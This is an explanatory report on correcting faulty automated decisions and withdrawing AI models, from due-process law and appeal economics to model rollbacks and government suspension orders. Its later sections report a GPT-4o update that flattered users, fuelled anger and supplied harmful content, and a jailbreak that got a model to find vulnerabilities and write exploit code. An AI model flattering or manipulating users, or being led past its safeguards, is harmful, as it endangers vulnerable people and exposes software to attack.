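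Reviewers who defer to the computer make holds less useful. If they catch 40% of the errors, the limit on the length of a hold drops from 2.4 days to 1.2. A hold is also hard to justify if the agency can easily reverse the decision. If catching the error early saves £10 instead of £500, the hold should last no more than about an hour.

An agency can do better by holding only the riskiest cases. Suppose half of the errors are in one tenth of the cases, which the agency can identify in advance. In that tenth, 15% of decisions are wrong, and a hold of up to 12 days is worthwhile. For the rest, a hold is worthwhile only up to about 1.3 days.

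Who bears the cost of waiting depends on the decision. If the office holds a new award, the claimant goes without money, but if it holds a decision to stop a benefit, it keeps paying a claimant who may not be entitled to the money.

### Mathews v. Eldridge

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (Justice Powell, 1976), the US Supreme Court decided whether the government had to hold a hearing before it stopped paying a person's disability benefits. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take a person's property without "due process of law", and both sides accepted that the benefits counted as property.

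George Eldridge had received disability benefits since June 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain, and doctors later found that he had diabetes. In March 1972 he told a state agency, in answer to a questionnaire, that his condition had not improved. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that he no longer seemed to be disabled, giving its reasons and inviting more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. His payments stopped after July.

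He could have asked the agency to reconsider and then had a hearing before an administrative law judge. Instead he sued, relying on *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 case in which the Supreme Court had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments. Two lower courts agreed with him, but the Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to two.

Powell identified three factors for deciding what procedure the Constitution requires:

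1. The private interest that the government's action affects.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and how far additional safeguards would reduce the risk.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

On the private interest, Powell reasoned that a claimant who won would receive full back payment, so he could lose only an uninterrupted income. A decision came 10 to 11 months after the request for a hearing and more than a year after payments stopped. Powell accepted that this delay could cause significant hardship, but thought that welfare recipients would usually suffer more, because welfare depended on need and disability benefits did not.

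On the risk of error, he thought doctors' written reports usually settled disability cases, so a hearing would add less than in welfare cases, which often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth. The two sides offered very different error rates. Claimants won 58.6% of the appeals that went beyond reconsideration, but only 12.2% of all benefit denials were reversed at any stage. Without the reversals made at reconsideration, which took a median of two months, the figure was 3.3%.

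As with the Medicare Advantage refusals, none of these figures measures mistakes exactly. Powell objected that the 58.6% covered only appealed cases, but the 12.2% counts every unappealed decision as correct. The 3.3% leaves out most of the known errors because the agency corrected them fairly quickly. Claimants could also submit new evidence at any stage, and 30% to 40% of appealed cases in 1973 involved a new medical examination.

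In weighing the government's interest, Powell expected most claimants to request a hearing if they would be paid until it took place. He thought the government would recover little of the money from those who lost, and that other claimants might bear the cost because funds were limited. He did not estimate the amount.

Justice Brennan, joined in dissent by Justice Marshall, called the majority's view of the hardship speculative. He pointed out that after the benefits stopped, a lender foreclosed on Eldridge's home and the family's furniture was repossessed, so Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Back payment a year later would not undo that. The majority had recognised this problem earlier in its opinion, when it allowed Eldridge to sue without first finishing his appeals, partly because he had an arguable claim that back payments could not fully compensate him.

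### Putting a price on mistakes

The three factors closely resemble a calculation Posner had proposed three years earlier. He argued that legal procedure should minimise the sum of the cost of errors and the direct cost of running the system, such as the time of lawyers, judges and witnesses. On this view, spending an extra dollar on procedure to avoid 99 cents' worth of error makes no sense.

Posner applied this to hearings before government agencies. The expected cost of error is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. A hearing is therefore worthwhile if

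(reduction in the probability of error) × (cost of an error) > (cost of the hearing)

The terms correspond roughly to Powell's second, first and third factors. The calculation for holding a decision has the same form, with the cost of waiting replacing the cost of the hearing.

Higher stakes make a hearing more valuable. But Posner noted that people spend more to contest a case when more depends on it, which makes a mistake less likely, so a group of large cases might produce less total harm from error than a group of small ones. He did not think this weakened the argument for hearings, because someone who is refused a hearing on disputed facts cannot reduce the risk of error by spending more to contest the case.

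He conceded that such estimates would rarely be better than crude approximations. They also require someone to assign a value to every kind of mistake, and critics of *Mathews* doubt that this is possible. Lawson, Ferguson and Montero agree in *Oh Lord, Please Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood!* that the three factors have no common unit. A judge can consider both a family's risk of losing its home and an agency's budget, but the factors do not determine which should prevail.

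A different criticism is that the test measures procedure only by its accuracy. Mashaw's *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* argues that the Court concentrated on technique and neglected the values that due process protects, including dignity. Mashaw argued that people who have no part in a decision about themselves feel alienated and lose self-respect, even if the result is correct. If he is right, an agency with a perfectly accurate program would still have a reason to hear claimants.

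Lawson and colleagues traced the three factors to the brief that the government's lawyers wrote, and found that each factor matched one of the government's arguments against Eldridge. The lawyers stressed accuracy because they expected to show that hearings would add little to it. The trade unions that supported Eldridge accepted the three factors but argued that he should win on them.

Lawson and colleagues nevertheless defend *Mathews*. They think the Court meant only to give lawyers and judges a shared vocabulary for arguing about fairness, and that courts later made the mistake of treating the factors as a test that produces answers. By 1981 the Supreme Court was describing them as elements to balance and weigh. Agencies should be similarly cautious with the suspension threshold. It shows which estimates matter and how they affect the answer, but a threshold of 33% is not precise if the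 agency guessed *B* and *L*.

The facts behind the 1976 decision have also changed. *Adaptable Due Process* argues that courts may need to weigh the factors again for welfare, because agencies now stop benefits based on automated decisions that recipients find hard to challenge. More recipients have jobs they could put at risk by attending a hearing, and fewer can get a lawyer. Lukoff, in *Mailing It In*, adds that agencies still rely on mailed letters, although many people on low incomes have unstable housing. A claimant who never receives the letter cannot use even a good appeal process.

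### Why appeals can be a cheap way to correct errors

The majority in *Mathews* let payments stop first partly because claimants could appeal afterwards. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains why this can be economical. People often know whether the decision in their own case was wrong. If those with wrong decisions appeal and others don't, a higher tribunal can correct many errors while hearing only a few cases. This may cost less than making every first decision more carefully. Shavell argues that it also explains why the losing party starts an appeal, rather than the tribunal choosing which cases to review.

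Suppose 30 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and reviewing one costs £50. Reviewing them all costs £50,000, or about £1,667 for each error found. If 40 people appeal and 20 of them have wrong decisions, reviewing only the appeals costs £2,000, or £100 for each error found, but misses the other ten errors.

The saving depends on claimants knowing whether the program treated them correctly. If they cannot tell, and 40 of them appeal at random, those appeals will contain 1.2 errors on average, and each error found will again cost about £1,667. A right to an explanation can therefore make appeals cheaper for the agency as well as fairer to the claimant. Even well-informed people may not appeal, as the low appeal rates in Medicare Advantage suggest, so 25 errors could easily remain in the example instead of ten.

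In *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, the economist Edward Schwartz questioned Shavell's assumption that appeal judges look only at the trial and draw no conclusion from the fact that someone appealed. If mostly people with good cases appeal, the appeal is itself evidence of an error. Judges who reason this way might reverse decisions too readily, which would encourage people with weak cases to appeal as well. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, answered that he did not consider the criticisms a problem for his model. An agency can reduce the risk that reviewers reverse too readily by mixing appealed cases with randomly chosen ones and not telling reviewers which are which, provided the appeal contains no new evidence.

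Appeals can also prevent errors. Shavell's later paper, *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (2006), models an official who would like to depart from the correct decision but wants to avoid an appeal. Suppose the correct payment is £1,000, the official would prefer to pay £700, and an appeal costs the claimant £100. The claimant will appeal against anything below £900, so the official pays £900 and no appeal takes place. Cheaper appeals bring the payment closer to £1,000.

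In this model, the threat of an appeal costs nothing, whereas random checks work only if someone does them. This advantage shrinks when officials cannot predict who will appeal, because some appeals then take place, and Shavell accepts that their cost may exceed their benefit.

A program does not change its decisions to avoid appeals. Its operator may change the program, but only if successful appeals cost the operator money or lead a manager to ask questions. If the operator pays each successful claimant and leaves the program alone, the program will keep making the same error for everyone who does not appeal.

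The threat is also weaker when only one side can appeal, as in Social Security. An official who wrongly wants to pay £1,300 can do so, because the claimant will not object. If the other side could also appeal at a cost of £100, the official would pay no more than £1,100.

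## Withdrawing a model version

The developer of a hosted model decides which version answers each request. How fast it can switch versions depends mostly on what it prepared before the release.

### Switching to an older version

Developers usually give each version its own identifier, such as the model's name and a release date. Software that uses the model can request either a dated version or a general name, which the developer can point to any version. To roll back, the developer points the general name to an older version. Every program that uses the general name then gets that version without any change to its code.

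A program that requests a dated version keeps getting it until the developer retires that identifier. This protects customers from unexpected changes, but it can also keep a faulty version in use after everyone else has stopped using it. The developer therefore has to retire the faulty version's identifier and warn the customers who depend on it.

The older version also needs computers to run on. If the developer has reassigned them to the new version, engineers must load the old weights again and check that the service can handle the traffic. They may move requests back in batches to avoid an outage. If they do this at a steady rate over 24 hours, about half of that day's requests still reach the faulty version.

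Developers can limit the damage from a faulty version with a staged release, which sends a new version to a small share of users first. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, a new version gives a harmful answer in one conversation in 1,000, and the developer takes two days to notice. A full release would produce 20,000 harmful answers in that time, compared with 200 for a release to 1% of conversations. The smaller release still covers 100,000 conversations a day, so the fault will almost certainly occur, but someone still has to recognise it.

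### The deployment-corrections framework

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, published the first full framework for restricting or withdrawing a released model. They wrote it for hosted models that could cause a catastrophe, such as by helping someone design a pathogen, but most of the tools suit lesser faults too. They sort them into five types:

| Type of correction | Examples |
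|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block certain people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour, or the number of applications built on the model |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filter dangerous outputs, shorten the text the model can take into account, or stop customers training it further |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from the web and other software |
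| Shutdown | Withdraw the model from the market, cut the power, or delete it |

Developers can combine these options, for example by letting an emergency service on an approved list keep the model while everyone else goes back to an older one. But attackers could break into the accounts on an approved list. In one of the framework's hypothetical cases, a company considers keeping access for trusted customers but decides on a complete shutdown because of this risk. A shutdown may also have to include earlier versions if nobody knows whether they have the same fault.

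Withdrawing a model version has four stages. In the preparation stage, the developer considers what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting, and decides who may act. O'Brien and colleagues suggest learning from Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the production line stop it. The developer also agrees with the customers whose uses are most critical on what they will use if the model is withdrawn, which may be an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

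Next, staff and software monitor for signs of trouble, sort real incidents from false alarms, and pass the serious ones to someone with authority. Some faults develop too fast for this process, so the developer may let software impose a restriction by itself. In another imaginary case, software closes a service to all but essential users once more than 3% of responses are unsatisfactory.

The third stage, execution, consists of containment, which stops the harm from spreading, and remediation, which fixes its cause. If a user has obtained a design for a pathogen and circulated it, closing the account no longer stops the harm from spreading. The developer must still repair the model, or someone else will get the same answer.

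In the last stage, recovery and follow-up, the developer tests the repaired model, ideally with outside help, before restoring it. The developer also informs customers, considers refunds and works out why earlier checks missed the problem.

The framework was a proposal, illustrated with invented incidents. Companies had made few promises of this kind at the time. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) found that the voluntary commitments leading AI companies made in July 2023 left considerable gaps in monitoring and incident response after release.

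Company policies have since filled part of the gap. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies and finds conditions for halting deployment in nine. Most of the commitments it quotes concern whether to release a model in the first place. Anthropic's policy at the time, since replaced, also covered released models. If one needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could supply, the company would first try interim measures, such as blocking some responses or using a weaker model for one subject. If those failed, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one.

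### Why developers hesitate to withdraw a model

A company that can withdraw a model may still be reluctant to do so. O'Brien and colleagues expect a developer that withdraws a model to lose money and reputation, especially if the withdrawal breaks customers' products and those customers move to a competitor. Customers may also sue if their contracts do not allow the withdrawal. If a contract guarantees a minimum uptime, the developer could even restore a dangerous model too early to meet it, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend including an exception for emergencies.

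Competition can also discourage a cautious company from withdrawing a model, because it may lose business to a rival whose model has the same fault. The company may also doubt that withdrawal will achieve much if open-weight models will soon be able to do the same things. Companies could share information about faults, or pool the losses from withdrawals in a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do for some of their risks. The framework could also do some harm if developers test less before release because they expect to correct mistakes afterwards.

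These pressures grow as more people build on a model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. Few customers could have come to depend on either in that time. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would be slower to withdraw models that many other products relied on. OpenAI quickly withdrew one version of GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and reversed another withdrawal under pressure from users.

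### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's second account of the problem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

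By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. In the framework's terms, the prompt change served to contain the fault and the rollback removed it.

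Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its pre-release checks did not test for it. The tests it did run had good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

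That trial was very unlikely to expose the fault, because it judged the model partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a new training signal based on the same ratings. A model that flatters people tends to do well on both. The testers' doubts were weak evidence, but they didn't come from those ratings. Postponing a change of this kind for a week would have done little harm, so by the reasoning behind the suspension threshold, the doubts were enough to justify waiting.

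OpenAI's explanation of the cause changed within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second account described several changes, including ones to memory and the freshness of the model's data, that had each looked beneficial but may have done harm in combination. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together seemed to have weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A company can roll back an update before it knows the cause, but doing so also removes any improvements the update made.

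Willison (2025), a software developer who had called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin", compared the fuller second one to a good report on a service outage. In it, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements looked good, and to give some volunteers early access. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected few people to notice.

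A later update shows the last promise in practice. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced the 7 October version of GPT-6 Luna, the model in its free service, with one that gave shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own safety document disclosed that the new version made more factual errors than the one it replaced on all six measures, though fewer than the August model. Scores on OpenAI's hardest set of health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100.

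The disclosure was incomplete. OpenAI showed the factual error rates only in a chart, without figures, and its announcement included no comparison showing that flattery had decreased. Users of the free service could learn that the new version was less accurate, but not whether it was much less flattering.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The April rollback had taken about as long.

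Users had practical and personal reasons to want GPT-4o back. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas, and that they preferred the model's warmth and conversational style. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some had grown attached to a model known for pleasing people. Part of what they missed in August was therefore a milder form of the eagerness to please that had led OpenAI to roll back an update in April. When a developer removes such a fault, some users may think the model has become worse.

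The second removal went more slowly. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. By then OpenAI had made newer models warmer and let users adjust the models' style, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in April 2025, 0.1% would be 500,000, although fewer people use it on any single day. The percentage understates demand if it includes free users, because OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for subscribers.

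Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. Existing conversations moved to newer models by default, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026) reported that some users still grieved publicly. OpenAI retired GPT-4o only from ChatGPT and kept it available through the API, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

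The GPT-4o case partly supports the framework's prediction about dependence. Users made OpenAI restore the model after it was withdrawn in August, and advance notice and substitute models made the second withdrawal easier. But the August withdrawal was not an emergency measure, so the case does not show that OpenAI would restore a model it considered dangerous.

### Withdrawals and restrictions in 2026

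Most of the withdrawals that made news in the summer of 2026 involved a single feature. In July Meta released Muse Image, an image generator, with a feature that let people create pictures based on photos in public Instagram accounts. Account holders were included by default and had to change a setting to opt out. Meta removed the feature within a week. In a statement quoted in The National's *Why the Meta chief AI officer's 'moral imperative' push is so hollow* (2026), the company conceded that the feature "missed the mark". Gulf News' *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash* describes the removal as a pause, with no decision on whether the feature would return.

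*Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google withdrew an AI feature from Google Earth after a day. That feature, Tay and Galactica were all available too briefly for many people to depend on them. These cases suggest that companies will act quickly when withdrawal causes little disruption, but they provide little evidence of what companies would do with a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year.

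A developer can restrict a model for particular uses. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This was a precaution from the start, not a recall, but developers can use the same technique to move traffic after a fault. Researchers then discovered that Anthropic was also weakening the model's help with AI development and had not told the affected users. After criticism, Anthropic apologised and promised to show users when an older model was answering, according to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*.

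Hidden restrictions make later corrections harder. If a company's records show that Fable 5 wrote a report when Opus 4.8 actually did, someone searching for the effects of a fault in Opus 4.8 will miss that report. A service that changes models during a conversation should therefore label each output with the identifier of the version that produced it.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring an old version affects only future answers. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that during the April episode ChatGPT supplied statements celebrating hunger to a user who asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder. Infobae reports another user's claim that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine. The rollback on Monday did not help anyone who had already acted on such an answer.

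The older version may also have the fault. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* discusses reports of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and argues that the update made an existing pattern much worse. If so, the rollback returned users to the earlier level of the problem.

A faulty model may also have fine-tuned copies, because customers often train a copy further on their own examples. Changing the original does not change these copies, because each has its own weights. If a copy runs on the developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it too, provided the developer's records show which version it came from.

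A fault can also spread through distillation, in which a company collects a model's answers and trains a second, usually smaller, model to imitate them. If the company uses 100,000 answers and the fault affects 2% of them, the new model learns from 2,000 bad examples. That model may run on computers the original developer doesn't know about. To remove the fault, the new model's owner would have to find the bad examples and retrain the model without them, or train it further to counteract them.

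Software built around the withdrawn version can also fail after a rollback. An insurer's program might require replies in a fixed format, which the older version might not match exactly. O'Brien and colleagues note that reducing how much text a model can take into account would make longer prompts unusable. Software may also fail silently. If a claims program reads a missing field as zero, the rollback has replaced one source of wrong decisions with another, so customers need to test their software with the older version before relying on it.

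### Open weights

Downloaded weights run on the user's own computer without contacting the publisher, so the publisher can't withdraw them by redirecting traffic or closing accounts. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable. A hosted model can end up in the same position if someone steals or leaks its weights.

The publisher can still delist the model by removing its download page. Suppose people download a model 40,000 times in its first week and 2,000 times a week after that. Delisting it after one week would prevent about 102,000 downloads over the rest of the year, if nobody uploaded a copy elsewhere. The first 40,000 copies would remain, and anyone with one could upload it again.

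How much a withdrawal achieves depends on what is wrong with the model. If it gives bad medical advice, most users will want to stop using it, and a delisting with a clear warning and a repaired version may reach many of them. If it helps people design weapons, the main danger comes from users who ignore the warning and keep using it.

Companies that rent out computing power could also help enforce a withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale AI services run on such companies' machines, whoever made the model. A cloud company could identify a customer running a withdrawn model and shut the service down, although it might need intrusive monitoring to tell which model the customer was using. It could not stop someone from running a small model on a laptop.

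Open weights can also put hosted models at risk. In the framework's complete shutdown case, attackers had used another company's leaked model to devise prompts that defeated the hosted model's filters. The company hosting the model could withdraw it, but the leaked model remained available for further attacks.

Supporters of open weights reply that users benefit when nobody can recall a model, because nobody can take it away from them. GPT-4o's admirers would not have needed to petition OpenAI if they had owned a copy. An agency that keeps the exact weights behind its past decisions can rerun those decisions years later, whereas one that relied on a hosted model may find that the developer has retired it. Outsiders can also study an open model without permission and publish a repair without waiting for a publisher that has lost interest.

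This is a strong argument for faults that users want to fix. It is weaker for faults they don't know about, because a repaired version helps only those who install it, and the publisher usually has no list of people to notify. Faults are also not easy to see in the weights, which are billions of unlabelled numbers. The access that lets one user repair a model also lets another remove its safeguards through further training.

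O'Brien and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to give outsiders more than superficial access to a model, and recommend looking for ways to do so without publishing the weights. For example, a developer could let approved researchers examine the model on its own computers. The researchers could find faults and propose repairs, and the developer could still withdraw the model, but users would again depend on the developer to keep it running.

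## Government power to order a model withdrawn

If a developer hesitates to withdraw a hosted model, a government may make the decision for it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, and within hours the company switched both off for all customers worldwide. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the restriction as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

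### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. Fable 5 has extra safeguards to block that ability, and Anthropic released it to the public in June. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards.

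On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing (Mondaq, *AI*, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak for Fable 5. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, they got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive reportedly warned the Treasury Secretary. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw its models voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

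At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's employees.

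The order still allowed Americans to use both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

Greenberg Traurig's lawyers warned that a customer's internal software might send requests to the models on behalf of foreign employees who never opened a chat window. Companies had to find every program that used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including any that switched to Anthropic's newest model automatically. The lawyers also advised them to record when access stopped and which model they used instead.

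The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign employees use it, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included about 100 US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but the government could choose who used it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

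White House officials initially demanded a guarantee that nobody could get round the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts doubted that any company could give one, and the government eventually accepted less than a guarantee. Anthropic trained a new filter that almost always blocks the technique Amazon had found, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards.

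On 30 June Lutnick wrote that the two models no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these included giving the government early access to new models and working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Anthropic restored access to both models on 1 July.

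### The dispute over the jailbreak

The letter gave no reason for the restrictions. The public heard much of the government's case from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, as summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable, the government asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety.

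In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call from Amazon. S&P Global (2026) reports that he referred questions about the analysis to CAISI.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account, saying that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic expected somebody to discover a broader jailbreak eventually, but thought that withdrawing models over narrow ones would halt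 almost all new releases across the industry.

Each account comes from a party with a lot at stake, but there is outside support for parts of both. Amazon's researchers obtained some exploit code, which Anthropic's statement did not mention. On the other side, R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought ordinary defenders would ask such questions. Neither point shows how much the technique would have helped a real attacker.

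That was the main point in dispute, because suspending a model prevents only the harm that attackers could not do as easily with another one. If GPT-5.5 was equally useful to them, the shutdown achieved little, even though the jailbreak was real. If the jailbreak unlocked most of Mythos 5's capabilities, even a small chance of misuse might have justified a suspension, by the reasoning behind the suspension threshold.

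Some people suspected that the government's real motive for the June order was its earlier dispute with Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from its Pentagon contract. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities.

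This history makes retaliation plausible but doesn't prove it. Amazon had reported a fault in Anthropic's model, not in its rivals'. Kahn also quotes a security researcher who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to a company to tell it that certain exports now need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letters take effect without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. Kessler told the committee that they also don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments,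 which review applications for export licences.

The Commerce Department based its June letter on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for seeing such a risk. But they found no precedent for using the second provision to restrict all foreign nationals, whether Canadian programmers or Russian intelligence officers.

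It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything, because someone who uses a hosted model never obtains its weights. The department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

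Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputes a reply the government might make, that giving a foreign company access to a model might amount to giving it the technology because the company could copy the model through distillation. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the original source code.

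Rozenshtein suggests a stronger argument, that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. That might justify controls on dangerous answers, but the letter restricted the models themselves, including their use for ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets and essays.

No court has decided whether the government had the power to issue the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with developers in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel it but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A short suspension can easily end without a ruling, because the customer gets the model back before a judge can decide. The government then keeps its disputed power. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has tools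 to limit a model's distribution.

### Withdrawal powers in the European Union

The AI Act first requires companies to act on their own. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. The EU postponed this duty, among others, in July 2026, so it will not apply before December 2027.

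If the provider does not act, a national authority can intervene under Article 79. The authority must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds that the system breaks the Act, it orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the provider has not taken adequate action by then, the authority can ban or withdraw the system in its own country. Other EU countries must take similar measures if neither they nor the European Commission objects within three months.

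General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, come under the Commission instead. Article 93 lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Before making a request, it may hold talks with the provider and give legal force to any promises the provider makes.

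Article 93 is vague about the evidence the Commission needs to order a model withdrawn. To require a provider to reduce a risk, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated grounds for concern about a systemic risk, but the clause on withdrawal requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate". EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately, so a court would probably expect stronger evidence for a withdrawal than for a milder measure, but providers cannot tell from the article how much stronger.

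Articles 79 and 93 both normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. The authority can act first in an emergency, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The authority must also give its exact reasons, which Anthropic did not receive on 12 June.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has gone further than suspension and made companies delete models. It has usually done this because a company obtained or used people's data unlawfully, on the principle that companies should not keep products they built with data they had no right to use.

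In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and had kept photos after promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and the models it had developed with its users' pictures. A 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, required the company to destroy algorithms built from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

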